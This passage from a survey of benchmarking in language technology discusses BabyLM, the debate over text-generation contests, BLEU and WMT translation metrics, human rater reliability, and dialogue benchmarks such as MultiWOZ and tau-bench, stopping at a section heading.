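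Wang and Heckel's method needs only one labelled example. The model first practises on that example, and then on the benchmark's questions without their answers. It answers each question several times, and the procedure rewards answers that match the most common one. Changing the labelled example changed the result by less than one point. When Wang and Heckel applied the method to a model with 7 billion weights and to versions that others had trained further to reason, the average gap of 27 points between the original model and those versions almost disappeared. One version, which had learned from the outputs of a much stronger model, kept its lead.

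Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning were only familiarity with the task. That may be too strong, because rewarding a model for consistent answers could teach it some of the same skills that the other versions had learned earlier, in which case both gains were real. They did check that the gains carried over to questions the model hadn't practised on. This rules out the possibility that it had merely fitted particular questions, but it could still have learned more than the format.

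### Shared text and fixed budgets

Another approach is to give everybody the same text. Several large collections of web text are free to download, including C4 and FineWeb-Edu. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) adds reference models trained on such collections by one published procedure, so that others can compare new methods and datasets against them. On C4 and FineWeb-Edu, its models trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) matched or beat reference models trained on 350 billion by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Details of the training procedure apparently made more difference than the extra text, so sharing the text alone is not enough to make models comparable.

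The project also warns that the ranking of two methods can change with model size, so a fair comparison has to cover a range of sizes, whereas ImageNet entrants needed only one good network. Using the reference models is also optional, while every team that entered the ImageNet challenge was scored on ImageNet's pictures.

BabyLM is closer to ImageNet because it is a contest with rules about training. It began in 2023, partly out of interest in how children learn language from so little input. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a fourth edition with two standard tracks, for models trained on less than 100 million words and less than 10 million. The higher limit is about the amount of text ULMFiT used in 2018. A new track covers English, Dutch and Chinese.

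Such rules make it possible to compare model designs on the same text, as *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) does. Language models normally split words into pieces by a fixed scheme chosen before training. The paper tests models that learn the splitting during training against models of the same basic design with fixed splitting. All the models trained on the organisers' text, going through it ten times. For one design, a relative of BERT, learned splitting raised the average over six tests from 49.4 to 53.7, where guessing would give 42.9. For a design based on GPT-2, the average rose only from 50.6 to 50.8, with gains on two tests and losses on four. Because the text was the same, the 4.3-point gain can't be due to more or better training text, an explanation nobody could rule out for BERT's lead over GPT.

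However, the rules do not limit computing power, only the number of words and of passes through them, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) lists the content of the text among the choices that still matter. In a sister contest, described in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), teams must start from random weights but may use either the official 102 million words or their own collection within the same budget. Two entries can therefore still be trained on different text, though the amounts no longer differ by a factor of four. The Chinese contest also keeps its final tests hidden, which makes it harder to choose text to match them.

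Size is the larger difference from ImageNet. AlexNet won with about as much labelled data as anyone then used for recognising objects, and other researchers could use its design immediately. FineWeb-Edu's 1.4-trillion-token version is roughly ten thousand times as large as BabyLM's higher data limit. The winner of one 2025 BabyLM track, for models limited to 10 million words, changed which words it hid as training went on. A large laboratory could borrow this idea, but somebody would first have to test whether it still helps at a scale where a single training run costs far more than two graphics cards.

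## Why is generated text hard to score against stored answers?

In most of the language benchmarks described so far, a system answers with a label, a choice or a few words from a paragraph, so a program can compare the answer with a stored one. This is harder when a system has to write a text of its own, such as a weather report, because a huge number of versions would be acceptable and few would match a stored report word for word. In 2006 and 2007, researchers who built programs to generate text argued over whether a shared competition could work for their field.

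Natural language generation (NLG) was a small field. About 50 people attended its international conferences, and most of its programs turned data into text. Many other branches of language research already had a shared competition. When Ehud Reiter of the University of Aberdeen and Anja Belz of the University of Brighton proposed one for text generation, Scott and Moore (2006) gave eight reasons to be cautious in *An NLG evaluation competition*.

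Scott and Moore argued that a competition needs an agreed right output, and that text generation rarely has one unless someone distorts the task until it is pointless. The field also had no single task. Its programs drafted weather reports, wrote letters, captioned diagrams and answered people in dialogue, and what mattered most was whether each program suited its purpose. The programs also started from different inputs, such as raw share prices or a logical formula, and Scott and Moore feared that any agreed input would limit the theories researchers could test.

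Scott and Moore also distrusted automatic scores. For several years, translation researchers had been able to claim progress by reporting a higher score on a measure called BLEU, but new papers were showing that BLEU was a poor guide to good text. Finally, Scott and Moore asked who would pay. The existing contests had run on millions of dollars of American research funding, and even that did not guarantee results. In the DARPA Communicator programme, nine dialogue systems had performed the same task in an expensive evaluation, yet they reported that many people thought the field had learned "virtually nothing" from it about building better systems.

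### The replies, and a vote

The US National Science Foundation funded a meeting on comparing text generation systems through shared tasks, held in Arlington, Virginia, in April 2007. In the position papers, published as *Workshop on Shared Tasks and Comparative Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (2007), Belz pointed out that nobody knew which generation techniques generally worked best. Only two sets of results compared independently built systems, one on weather forecasts and one on regenerating text from the Wall Street Journal. Because applications varied, Belz proposed testing steps that many programs share, such as choosing how to refer to an object. Belz added that contests could be cheap, and that one that failed to interest people would "quietly go away".

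Reiter had mixed feelings about contests. Colleagues in information retrieval had said that TREC, their field's yearly contest, made academics neglect web search, because methods like Google's ranking of pages were no use in TREC's tasks. Reiter therefore wanted one-off contests, each scored in several ways. Using several measures would show how well they agreed and make it harder to say who had won, which Reiter considered an advantage.

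Dale and White report in *Shared Tasks and Comparative Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* that the organisers polled the audience three times in one day. In the morning people were about evenly split. Support dipped after the cautious talks and had recovered by evening, although some people said they had changed their minds. The cautious group then wrote a checklist for anyone planning a contest. Its questions included what an increase in the score would mean and whether the gain was worth the cost.

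### What the generation contests found

The first contest took place the same year. A program received a set of objects and had to choose which attributes to mention so that a reader could pick out one of them. The suggested default score was the Dice coefficient, which compares the program's attributes A with the attributes B that a person had used:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

Suppose a person wrote "the large red chair" and the program chose "the red chair". The score is twice the number of shared attributes divided by the total number used in both descriptions, or 4/5 = 0.8. But if the scene has only one red chair, the shorter description is just as good. The organisers saw signs of this problem in their results, where the descriptions most like human ones were not clearly the easiest to understand. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation*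 (Belz and Gatt, 2008) confirmed the problem with 15 systems, finding no significant correlation between similarity to human descriptions and how well readers did with the output.

Another group avoided stored answers by proposing GIVE, in which a program tells a person what to do next as they move through a simulated building. The score depends on whether the person completes the task and how long it takes, so the instructions can take any form. Despite the eight reasons, Moore helped develop the plan at the meeting. Byron, Koller and colleagues reported in 2009 that people played more than 1,100 games over the internet in the first round. The drawback is that each new system needs new players.

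In a larger contest in 2017, programs had to describe restaurants from a list of facts, such as the name, the type of food and the price. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2020) compared 62 systems from 17 institutions. Neural networks scored well on word overlap and wrote natural sentences, but people rated some hand-built systems higher for overall quality. The field did get shared tasks that attracted entrants, but the tasks also confirmed one of Scott and Moore's objections, that automatic scores and human judgements could rank systems differently.

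### How BLEU scores a translation

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002. It compares a system's translation with one or more reference texts, translations that people have written and the organisers have stored. For each length n from one to four words, it computes pₙ, the share of the system's n-word sequences that also appear in a reference. It then combines them:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

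Two details prevent obvious tricks. Clipping counts a word only as often as it appears in the reference. If the reference is "the meeting was moved to Friday", the output "the the the the the the" gets 1/6 for single words instead of 6/6. The length penalty BP is 1 if the system's text is longer than the reference and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the system's text. Both words of the output "the meeting" appear in the reference in the same order, but the penalty multiplies its score by e^(1 − 6/2) = 0.14.

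Now take two more outputs for the same reference. One gets the day wrong, and the other says the right thing in different words, assuming the meeting had been due earlier. With sequences of only one and two words:

| | "the meeting was moved to Monday" | "they postponed it until Friday" |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 5 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
| Matching two-word sequences | 4 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Length penalty | 1 | 0.82 |
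| Score | √(5/6 × 4/5) = 0.82 | 0 |

The first translation gets the higher score, even though someone who relied on it would miss the meeting. If the organisers also store a second reference, "they postponed it to Friday", the correct translation's score rises to 0.63, which is still below the wrong one's.

BLEU's designers intended it for whole test sets rather than single sentences, and they expected such accidents to average out when the matches were added up. This works if the accidents lower every system's score about equally, but they lower it more for systems that use unusual wording. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), whom Scott and Moore cited, described an evaluation in which the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU score. People had helped to edit that entry, so its wording probably differed from that of the purely automatic ones.

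### Why translation was a partial success

Translation had the best chance of meeting Scott and Moore's conditions, because every system can be given the same source text, which largely determines what the output must say. WMT, a yearly workshop that later became a conference, has given research teams the same texts to translate since 2006. Its organisers make a new test set each year, recently from the newest texts they can find, so teams cannot tune their systems to one set for years as they could with ImageNet's validation pictures. The official ranking in the main contest is based on human ratings.

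WMT had something like an AlexNet moment in 2016. Until then, the usual systems assembled translations from stored phrases and their probabilities. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch of the University of Edinburgh entered neural networks in eight translation directions. Among systems that used only the permitted training data, human evaluators ranked these networks best or tied for best in seven of the eight.

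A year later, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the Transformer, the network design that GPT and BERT would use. Its main evidence was a BLEU score of 28.4 on WMT's 2014 English–German test, more than two points above the previous best. Despite its faults, BLEU on a shared test helped identify the design on which most language models are now based. It was good enough for this because the improvement was large and the model had not been trained to exploit BLEU's weaknesses.

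### Testing the tests

WMT's organisers also run contests for metrics. Each metric scores a set of translations, people rate the same translations, and the metric whose scores correlate best with the ratings wins. Learned metrics, which are neural networks trained on past human ratings to predict new ones, tended to do best. A learned metric can allow for "postponed" and "moved" meaning the same thing. Some learned metrics need no reference translation, only the original text and the translation being scored.

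These metrics are still weak at telling good translations apart. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on ratings from WMT's 2025 contest. Given two translations of the same passage, the metrics chose the one people had rated higher only 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Even so, a metric this weak can rank systems if the test is large enough, as unreliable labels can for image networks. Suppose people prefer system A's translation to system B's on 60% of passages, a lead of 20 points. A metric that is right 57% of the time and makes its mistakes at random will show a lead of only 2.8 points. Chance typically moves this lead by about three points over 1,000 passages, which is enough to hide it, but by only about one point over 10,000.

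The calculation fails if the mistakes favour one system, as they can when its developers have trained it on the metric. In 2025 a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, then had people rate the translations from 0 to 100:

| Translation from English into | Place by automatic metrics | Place by human ratings | Its human score | Best machine's score |
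|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1st | 1st to 4th | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Czech | 1st | 2nd | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Japanese | 1st | 8th to 12th | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1st | 11th to 16th | 3.2 | 77.0 |

(A range means that the ratings could not separate the systems in it.) Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the gap arose because the developers had trained their system using two metrics closely related to those in the automatic ranking. That probably doesn't fully explain the Arabic result. Raters there also gave scores near zero to several other systems with good automatic scores, perhaps because those systems had written standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. Either way, the automatic scores did not reflect a failure that was obvious to a reader. The developers' system was still good, and in ten language pairs it won among systems that met the contest's limits on size and openness.

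### When the stored answer is worse than the system's

A reference text is useful only if it is a good translation. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined WMT campaigns in which professional translators marked errors in both the references and the systems' output. The human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Depending on the language pair, 19% to 87% of reference passages contained at least one marked error.

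The broader contests also suggest that human references aren't always the best translations. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that human translations were in the top group for seven of 11 language pairs. In 2025 they were in the top group for six of 15. A system can therefore lose points by being better than the reference, as the best image networks could with ImageNet's labels. These results don't show that machines translate better than the best people can, because the professionals hired by the organisers don't necessarily have their work checked as a published book or a sworn translation would be.

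Kim and colleagues also put deliberate mistakes into references to test the metrics, and wrong names caused the most trouble. This is the Friday and Monday problem in reverse, since the mistake is in the stored answer. When one name in the reference was swapped for another, the two best learned metrics scored the translation higher against the wrong reference than against the right one in 23% and 27% of cases. Kim and colleagues conclude that no metric detects such errors, which seems too strong for these two, since they usually didn't favor the wrong reference. But in a ranking of nine translation systems, swapped names reversed the order of up to eight of the 36 pairs.

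### Translation contests without human references

WMT (2026) announced new rules for that year's contest. People would rate nearly all the entries, with no preliminary ranking by automatic scores, and many language pairs would have no human reference. WMT also made references an optional input in the companion contest for metrics.

Kanojia and colleagues tried to fill the gap with machine-made references. Seven models translated 3,277 documents under various instructions, learned metrics scored the roughly 80,000 results, and a program picked one translation for each document. In the first version, a language detector flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language. Nine of these were false alarms, but most of the others were in fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. Of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 came out in Russian. The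 metrics had given fluent translations high scores even when they were in the wrong language. The team fixed this by subtracting points whenever the detector found the wrong language.

The human ratings released later also showed that the program's picks varied widely in quality. On a 100-point scale, the translations it picked from GPT-5.5 or Gemini were within about two points of the strongest entries, while those it picked from the smaller open models were 14 to 17 points below the strongest entries. The metric the program used to choose had scored one of these open models, TranslateGemma, above both GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

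Yet scoring against the flawed references still ranked systems well. Kanojia and colleagues scored 30 systems with chrF, a relative of BLEU that compares sequences of letters, and checked the resulting ranking against the human one. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.83 with the machine-made references and 0.82 with human ones. If we ignore ties, 0.83 means that about 37 of the 435 pairs of systems were in the wrong order. As with ImageNet, the ranking was more trustworthy than the scores. GPT-5.5 did benefit unfairly from having written 23% of the references. It got the highest chrF score but came eighth in the human ratings.

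It is less clear how human translators compared with machines in 2026. Translations that people wrote from scratch ranked first in the published ratings. Translations that people made by correcting a machine's output ranked eighth when every rated passage counted equally, but second when every document did. The rankings differ because a software document could contain up to 37 passages, while a spoken document had only one. Raters also scored the systems on partly different documents, so these rankings are only a rough guide.

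### How far can we trust the raters?

All these comparisons treat human ratings as the truth, but raters are not very reliable, especially untrained ones. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) showed people stories, news articles and recipes and asked whether a person or a machine had written each. Participants were right 58% of the time for text by GPT-2 and 50% for text by its successor GPT-3, no better than guessing. Three kinds of short training raised the figure for GPT-3 to 55% at best.

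When crowd workers rate machine text as highly as human text, they may be missing a real difference in quality. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021), Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer gave the same stories to Mechanical Turk workers and to English teachers. The teachers rated the human stories higher than the machine's, but the workers, even carefully selected ones, did not. The workers did better when they saw a human story and a machine's story together.

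Translation researchers had the same experience. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark every error in translations from an earlier WMT contest. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the one based on WMT's original ratings and clearly favoured human translations over machine ones. Some learned metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did. Some earlier claims that machines had caught up with human translators therefore rested on ratings too coarse to show the difference. The results since 2024 are harder to dismiss this way because they come from professionals who mark individual errors.

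Professionals disagree too. In 2025 WMT's raters marked errors as minor or major and then gave each passage a score. For each language, all of them rated one shared batch, which shows how closely their scores correlate, with 1 for perfect agreement:

| Translation from English into | Raters | Agreement | Systems' scores, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 0.96 | 0.9 to 78.5 |
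| Bhojpuri | 4 | 0.85 | 1.7 to 94.9 |
| Ukrainian | 2 | 0.64 | 79.8 to 90.3 |
| Japanese | 40 | 0.28 | 67.8 to 89.2 |
| Chinese | 39 | 0.23 | 70.5 to 88.4 |
| Maasai | 4 | 0.17 | 0.5 to 9.8 |

The raters mostly agreed when some translations were useless and others good. They usually agreed much less when all the translations were decent, or all bad, as in Maasai, although Ukrainian was an exception. The learned metrics are also much better at spotting broken translations than at ranking usable ones.

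Raters also miss many errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares WMT's annotations with those from a more careful procedure. The careful annotators found 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, but WMT's annotators had marked only 21% of the errors that the careful ones found. Some of the extra errors may be matters of taste, but a rating that misses most of them can hardly separate two very good systems. For 2026, WMT planned to have people compare translations by evaluating several at once, as *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes. Karpinska and colleagues' results with stories suggest that this should help.

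### A benchmark for many kinds of writing

Outside translation, the most ambitious attempt at a common test was GEM, which Gehrmann, Adewumi and colleagues introduced in *The GEM Benchmark* (2021). It began with 11 datasets for tasks such as summarising news, simplifying sentences and describing tables of facts. A second version a year later had 40 datasets in 51 languages. The team knew the objections to BLEU and to single scores, so they reported many measures for each system and treated the metrics as things to be tested and replaced too. This was close to what Reiter had asked for in 2007.

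GEM reported dozens of numbers for each system, and those numbers might disagree. This is more honest than reporting a single score, but it gives researchers no clear target to beat. That is one reason GEM could not do for writing what ImageNet had done for images, where one number was enough to see that AlexNet had won in 2012.

Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) reviewed about 20 years of criticism of such tests in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*. They found that researchers had long known about most of the flaws and had proposed better methods, but few others had adopted them. The problem had grown more urgent because new models wrote so fluently that word overlap could often no longer be used to tell them apart. When they checked 66 recent papers against their own recommendations, they found much to improve. Change has probably been slow partly because a paper has to compare its results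 with those of earlier papers, which reported BLEU or something like it.

Human evaluation had not been much more careful. In 2023 a large group led by Belz and including Reiter looked for published human evaluations that they could repeat. Only 13% of the papers were practical to reproduce and had enough information available, either in the paper or from its authors. All but one of the experiments the group then selected had flaws that made repeating them questionable.

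### Which of the objections held?

Scott and Moore were right that text generation has no single correct output, and nobody has solved this problem with stored answers. Adding references helps only a little, as the example with the meeting shows. Translation is the easy case because the original text fixes the meaning, whereas a good reply in a conversation may have nothing in common with the stored one. Scott and Moore were also right to distrust metrics, but they underestimated how useful a bad metric can be. BLEU could detect the large improvements of 2016 and 2017. BLEU and its successors are least reliable when the systems are all good or when developers have trained them to score well on the metric.

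The objections about tasks and inputs have held up less well. One language model can now write a forecast, a letter and a translation. It also accepts almost any input as text, so researchers can now compare systems without first agreeing on a logical formula. But people still want different things from a forecast and a letter, which is why GEM needed so many datasets.

As for narrowing the field, research did move away from the linguistic theories that Scott and Moore wanted to protect. But their own field's contests were small, and neural networks displaced those theories after succeeding in translation and elsewhere. Reiter's fear about TREC fits translation better, since a rise in BLEU was enough for a translation paper for years.

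Belz was right that a contest with automatic scoring costs little to run. Human ratings cost far more, and WMT has had to find sponsors for them, including Google, Microsoft and Tencent. The ratings released for 2026 cover about 102,000 items. ImageNet's organisers paid once for labels on 150,000 validation and test pictures, and could then use them to score any network built afterwards. A rating of a translation applies only to that translation, so each new system's output needs new ratings.

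## What can a fixed set of conversations show about a dialogue system?

In a conversation, the system's reply changes what the person says next, whereas a translation system gets the same source text whatever it writes. Somebody might ask a booking service for a train to Birmingham. If the service asks which day, the person names a day. If it lists six trains, the person may pick one, ask about the price or complain about the list. A stored conversation contains only what one person said after one series of replies.

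The number of possible paths grows quickly. With five plausible replies at each of six turns, there are

5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 5⁶ = 15,625

paths, and a stored conversation records one of them. Even this assumes that the person always reacts to a given reply in the same way. With three possible reactions to each of the first five replies, the number is 15,625 × 3⁵, or about 3.8 million.

Many of these paths differ only in wording, and nobody needs to test all of them, just as ImageNet didn't need every photograph of a husky. But stored paths are not a fair sample of the ones a new system would take, because they follow the replies of a person or an older system. Testers usually handle this by discarding each reply after scoring it and giving the system the original conversation up to its next turn, so the system never has to continue from its own mistakes. Robotics has the same problem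 with filmed routes.

### Travel bookings and bus timetables

The DARPA Communicator evaluation, around 2000, avoided stored conversations by having people talk to nine travel-planning systems. According to Scott and Moore, many would claim that the field learned almost nothing from it. They also criticised its software. DARPA had wanted researchers to be able to replace one part of a complete system, such as the component that decides what to say next, with their own version. This never worked because the programme specified only how parts exchanged messages at a low level, not what each part should pass to the others.

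This may help explain the complaint, because no one can tell from a ranking of nine whole systems which part made the winner better. But Scott and Moore were arguing against a contest in their own field and reporting what they took to be a common opinion, so the complaint is weak evidence that comparing dialogue systems is pointless.

The Dialog State Tracking Challenge, which began in 2013 with recorded calls to a bus information line in Pittsburgh, isolated a part of the problem that could be tested on stored data. A program followed a recorded call and had to work out what the caller wanted, such as the route and the departure time. Because the program never spoke, its answers could not change the rest of the call, and each answer was right or wrong. The contest did not test how well a program could choose what to say.

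### Comparing replies with what a person said

Researchers who built chatbots for open conversation had no such task to score, so by 2016 many of them had borrowed BLEU, the word-overlap score from translation. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of how this can fail. One person asks what to do tonight, and another suggests a film. The stored reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A system that answers "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" scores zero, although its reply is good.

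To find out how much this matters, they took conversations from two collections, casual exchanges on Twitter and technical help from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus. For 20 conversations from each, they gathered five replies: one picked at random, three from different systems and one that a person had written. Twenty-five volunteers from their computer science department rated all 200 replies from 1 to 5, and the team dropped two volunteers who agreed too little with the rest. They then calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and several automatic measures:

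| Measure | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, counting sequences of one and two words | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, counting up to four words | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR, which also accepts synonyms | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE, based on the longest shared series of words | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Similarity of averaged word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

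On Ubuntu, none of the automatic measures correlated significantly with the ratings. On Twitter, some of BLEU's modest success came from common words and punctuation, since its correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.20 when the team removed them. Measures based on word vectors gave a high score to "i'm just so happy for you" as a reply to somebody who had written of never feeling sadder, probably because the vector for "happy" is close to the one for "welcome", which was in the stored reply.

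The measures could still make one system look clearly better than another. On Ubuntu, one network scored 0.58 by averaged word vectors and a simpler one scored 0.13, with margins of error of 0.003. Anyone who saw only those figures would have reported clear progress, but the measure was unrelated to what people thought of the replies.

With only 100 replies per collection, the true correlation behind the 0.36 could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.5. Liu and colleagues also used BLEU to score single replies, though its designers meant it for whole test sets. A weak measure can rank translation systems if the test set is large enough, and perhaps BLEU could have ranked chat systems on Twitter the same way. On Ubuntu, BLEU appeared to have no relation to quality, and if so, more data would not help.

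*On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification* (2016) examined another proposal, in which a system picks the true next line of a conversation from a list of candidates. This gives each item a right answer, but the test still follows the recorded conversation. Liu and colleagues hoped for a measure that took the conversation into account and learned from human ratings, though they worried that building one might be no easier than building a good chatbot. Researchers built such measures within a few years. Since then, human votes and language models acting as judges have largely taken over for open conversation, while tests of practical tasks check whether the system completed the task.

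### MultiWOZ

Researchers kept using BLEU for much longer than one would expect from the 2016 results. MultiWOZ, released in 2018, became one of the most popular dialogue benchmarks. It has about 10,000 typed conversations in which one person looks for a train, a hotel or a restaurant around Cambridge and another plays the information service. Systems are scored on BLEU and two other measures. The Inform rate is the share of conversations in which the system offered something that met the user's wishes, and the Success rate is the share in which it also gave every detail the user asked for, such as a phone number.

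Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, rescored 13 systems with one program. Developers had been replacing names and numbers in the replies with placeholders before scoring, and the 13 systems did this in five different ways. That alone could change a BLEU score by up to two points and reorder the systems. The Success rates varied far more:

| System | Success rate its developers reported | Rescored |
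|---|---|---|
| LAVA | 94.8% | 93.5% |
| UBAR | 81.8% | 70.3% |
| UniConv | 76.3% | 58.7% |
| SFN | 72.1% | 82.3% |

UniConv had seemed slightly better than SFN, but it was more than 20 points behind when both were scored the same way. UBAR's original score was high because its evaluation had used some of the correct answers. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since developers had used slightly different versions of the data. The organisers of ImageNet's contest had prevented this kind of confusion by scoring every entry on their own server.

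Even with perfect bookkeeping, other problems would have remained. Each reply followed the stored history, so a system could fail a conversation by naming the restaurant one turn earlier or later than the person had. The human replies reached a Success rate of only 90.9%, lower than LAVA's. Yet LAVA had the lowest BLEU score of the 13 systems and used 708 different three-word sequences, where people had used 25,212. It had evidently become very good at supplying the required details in a few stock phrases. Of the 1,000 user goals in the test, 174 also appeared in the data used to develop systems. Only two of the 13 papers had asked people to judge whole conversations, as Nekvinda and Dušek recommend.

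### Live contests, and doubts about a giant corpus

Two contests had people talk to the systems. In one of them, ConvAI2, held in 2018, chatbots took on short invented personalities. The organisers chose finalists by automatic scores and then had human judges talk to them. The entry that led on the automatic scores came second with the judges.

In the Alexa Prize, which Amazon started in 2016, university teams built chatbots meant to discuss popular topics for 20 minutes. *Review of SIGDial/SemDial 2017* (2017), a researcher's account of a dialogue conference, describes how Amazon put the entries on real Alexa devices, where a team could get up to 200 ratings a day. This solves the branching problem, since people react to what the chatbot says. But the ratings are noisy. If individual ratings on a five-point scale typically vary by 1.5 points, chance moves an average of 200 ratings by about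 0.1 points, so a team could easily miss a small improvement. Teams also can't test next year's chatbot on the same conversations, whereas ImageNet's developers could repeat their test as often as they liked.

The same writer asks why anyone should go out of their way to build "an ImageNet-sized dialogue corpus", and cites an experiment in which Igor Shalyminov and others tested a type of neural network from Facebook. On tidy artificial conversations about restaurants, the network was right 100% of the time. When the researchers added restarts and self-corrections, which people make constantly, its accuracy fell to 53%, even after training on such conversations. With about a thousand times as much training data, it reached 80.5%. A program with a hand-written grammar got everything right in both versions. The writer concludes that models should adapt to the data, rather than the other way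 round.

This was half right. Language models learned most of what they needed from ordinary text, so nobody needed a giant labelled collection of dialogue. But they used far more data, which the writer had hoped to avoid. For testing, a larger collection would have helped less than it did for images, because even a million stored conversations contain only the replies that people gave at the time.

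### A customer played by a language model

Once language models could hold a conversation, researchers could use one to play the human user. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an AI customer service agent on 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent can look up and change records in a database and has to follow written rules. Another model plays the customer, following instructions the agent can't see.

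In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper ones. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so Davis will take whichever saves more money but wants to know both amounts. To decide whether the agent passes, a program checks only that the database ends up with the bottle's return and no other change, and that the agent's messages contain 54.04 and 41.64. The customer and agent can therefore talk in any order and use any words. This avoids the problem of the 15,625 paths, as long as each task has exactly one correct outcome.

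Because both sides are models, the same task can go differently each time. Yao and colleagues therefore also measure the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts. If it succeeded in c of n trials, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. An agent that succeeds in six of eight trials scores 75% for one attempt, 15/28 = 54% for two and 15/70 = 21% for four. GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt but had less than a 25% chance of completing the same task eight times running.

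A successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), added telephone support, where the customer also has to act, for example by changing settings on a phone. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists a score of 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, so this part no longer separates the best models. Annotators found that the simulated customers had made mistakes in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of shop conversations and 16% of telephone support conversations. The mistakes made the task impossible in 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations respectively. An agent could hardly score 99.3% if 6% of telephone support conversations were still impossible, so somebody had presumably improved the simulated customer or the tasks by then. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has corrected many tasks in all three areas.

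### When the user doesn't say everything at once

Simulated users also allow a cleaner experiment, in which a model gets the same information either all at once or bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one, the model must work out how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if Jay makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The simulated user first asks how long until Jay is ready, then mentions the rate, then the target and finally the melting. A model that answers before learning about the melting will say 60/20 = 3 hours. The right answer is 60/(20 − 8) = 5 hours, and a model that relies too heavily on its first attempt may not reach it.

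Across six kinds of task, 15 models performed 39% worse on average when they received the information piece by piece. When they got all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording was not the main problem. The models' best attempts got only moderately worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled.

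It is less clear how much of this would happen with real people. Laban and colleagues think their figures are probably underestimates, because the simulated user always supplies all the necessary information eventually and never wanders off the subject. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the simulated user is part of the cause, because it carries on when the model has made a false assumption, where many people would object. A program that rewrote the user's messages to make the intention clear recovered much of the lost performance.

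*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) offers some evidence from real patients' questions. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on patients' first questions and 59.0 on their first follow-ups, and every other model also did worse on the follow-ups. But the patients wrote these follow-ups in response to other answers, not GPT-5's, and later questions may be harder.

The size of the drop depends heavily on the task. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, ran 1.5 million conversations with ten models that looked up documents to answer factual questions, and found an average loss of 11.7%. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), users asked for successive changes over eight turns. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost something that had worked before.

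Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested newer models with users who also change their minds. They arranged each conversation so that the last message completes an ordinary benchmark problem, which lets them use its stored answer. For GPT-5.5, with each kind of change happening twice:

| What the user does | School mathematics | Database queries |
|---|---|---|
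| Says everything at once | 99.0% | 80.0% |
| Adds details later | 96.0% | 76.0% |
| Corrects details | 97.0% | 77.0% |
| Switches from a related task | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71.0% |

Adding details now lowers a strong model's score only slightly, at least when done only twice, while switching tasks lowers it much more. The tests had only 200 mathematics problems and 100 queries, so differences of two or three points mean little.

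In the main version of this test, the user's messages are scripted and don't depend on the model's replies. The test can therefore show whether a model keeps track of what the user wants, provided the right final answer is the same whatever the model said earlier. It can't show whether the model asked a useful question, because the user's next message would be the same whatever the model asked.

Developers can also train models to reduce this loss. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models trained themselves on such conversations and recovered 75% to 100% of the lost performance. The 39% loss therefore describes the models of 2025 and is not a permanent limit.

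### Replacing the simulated user with people

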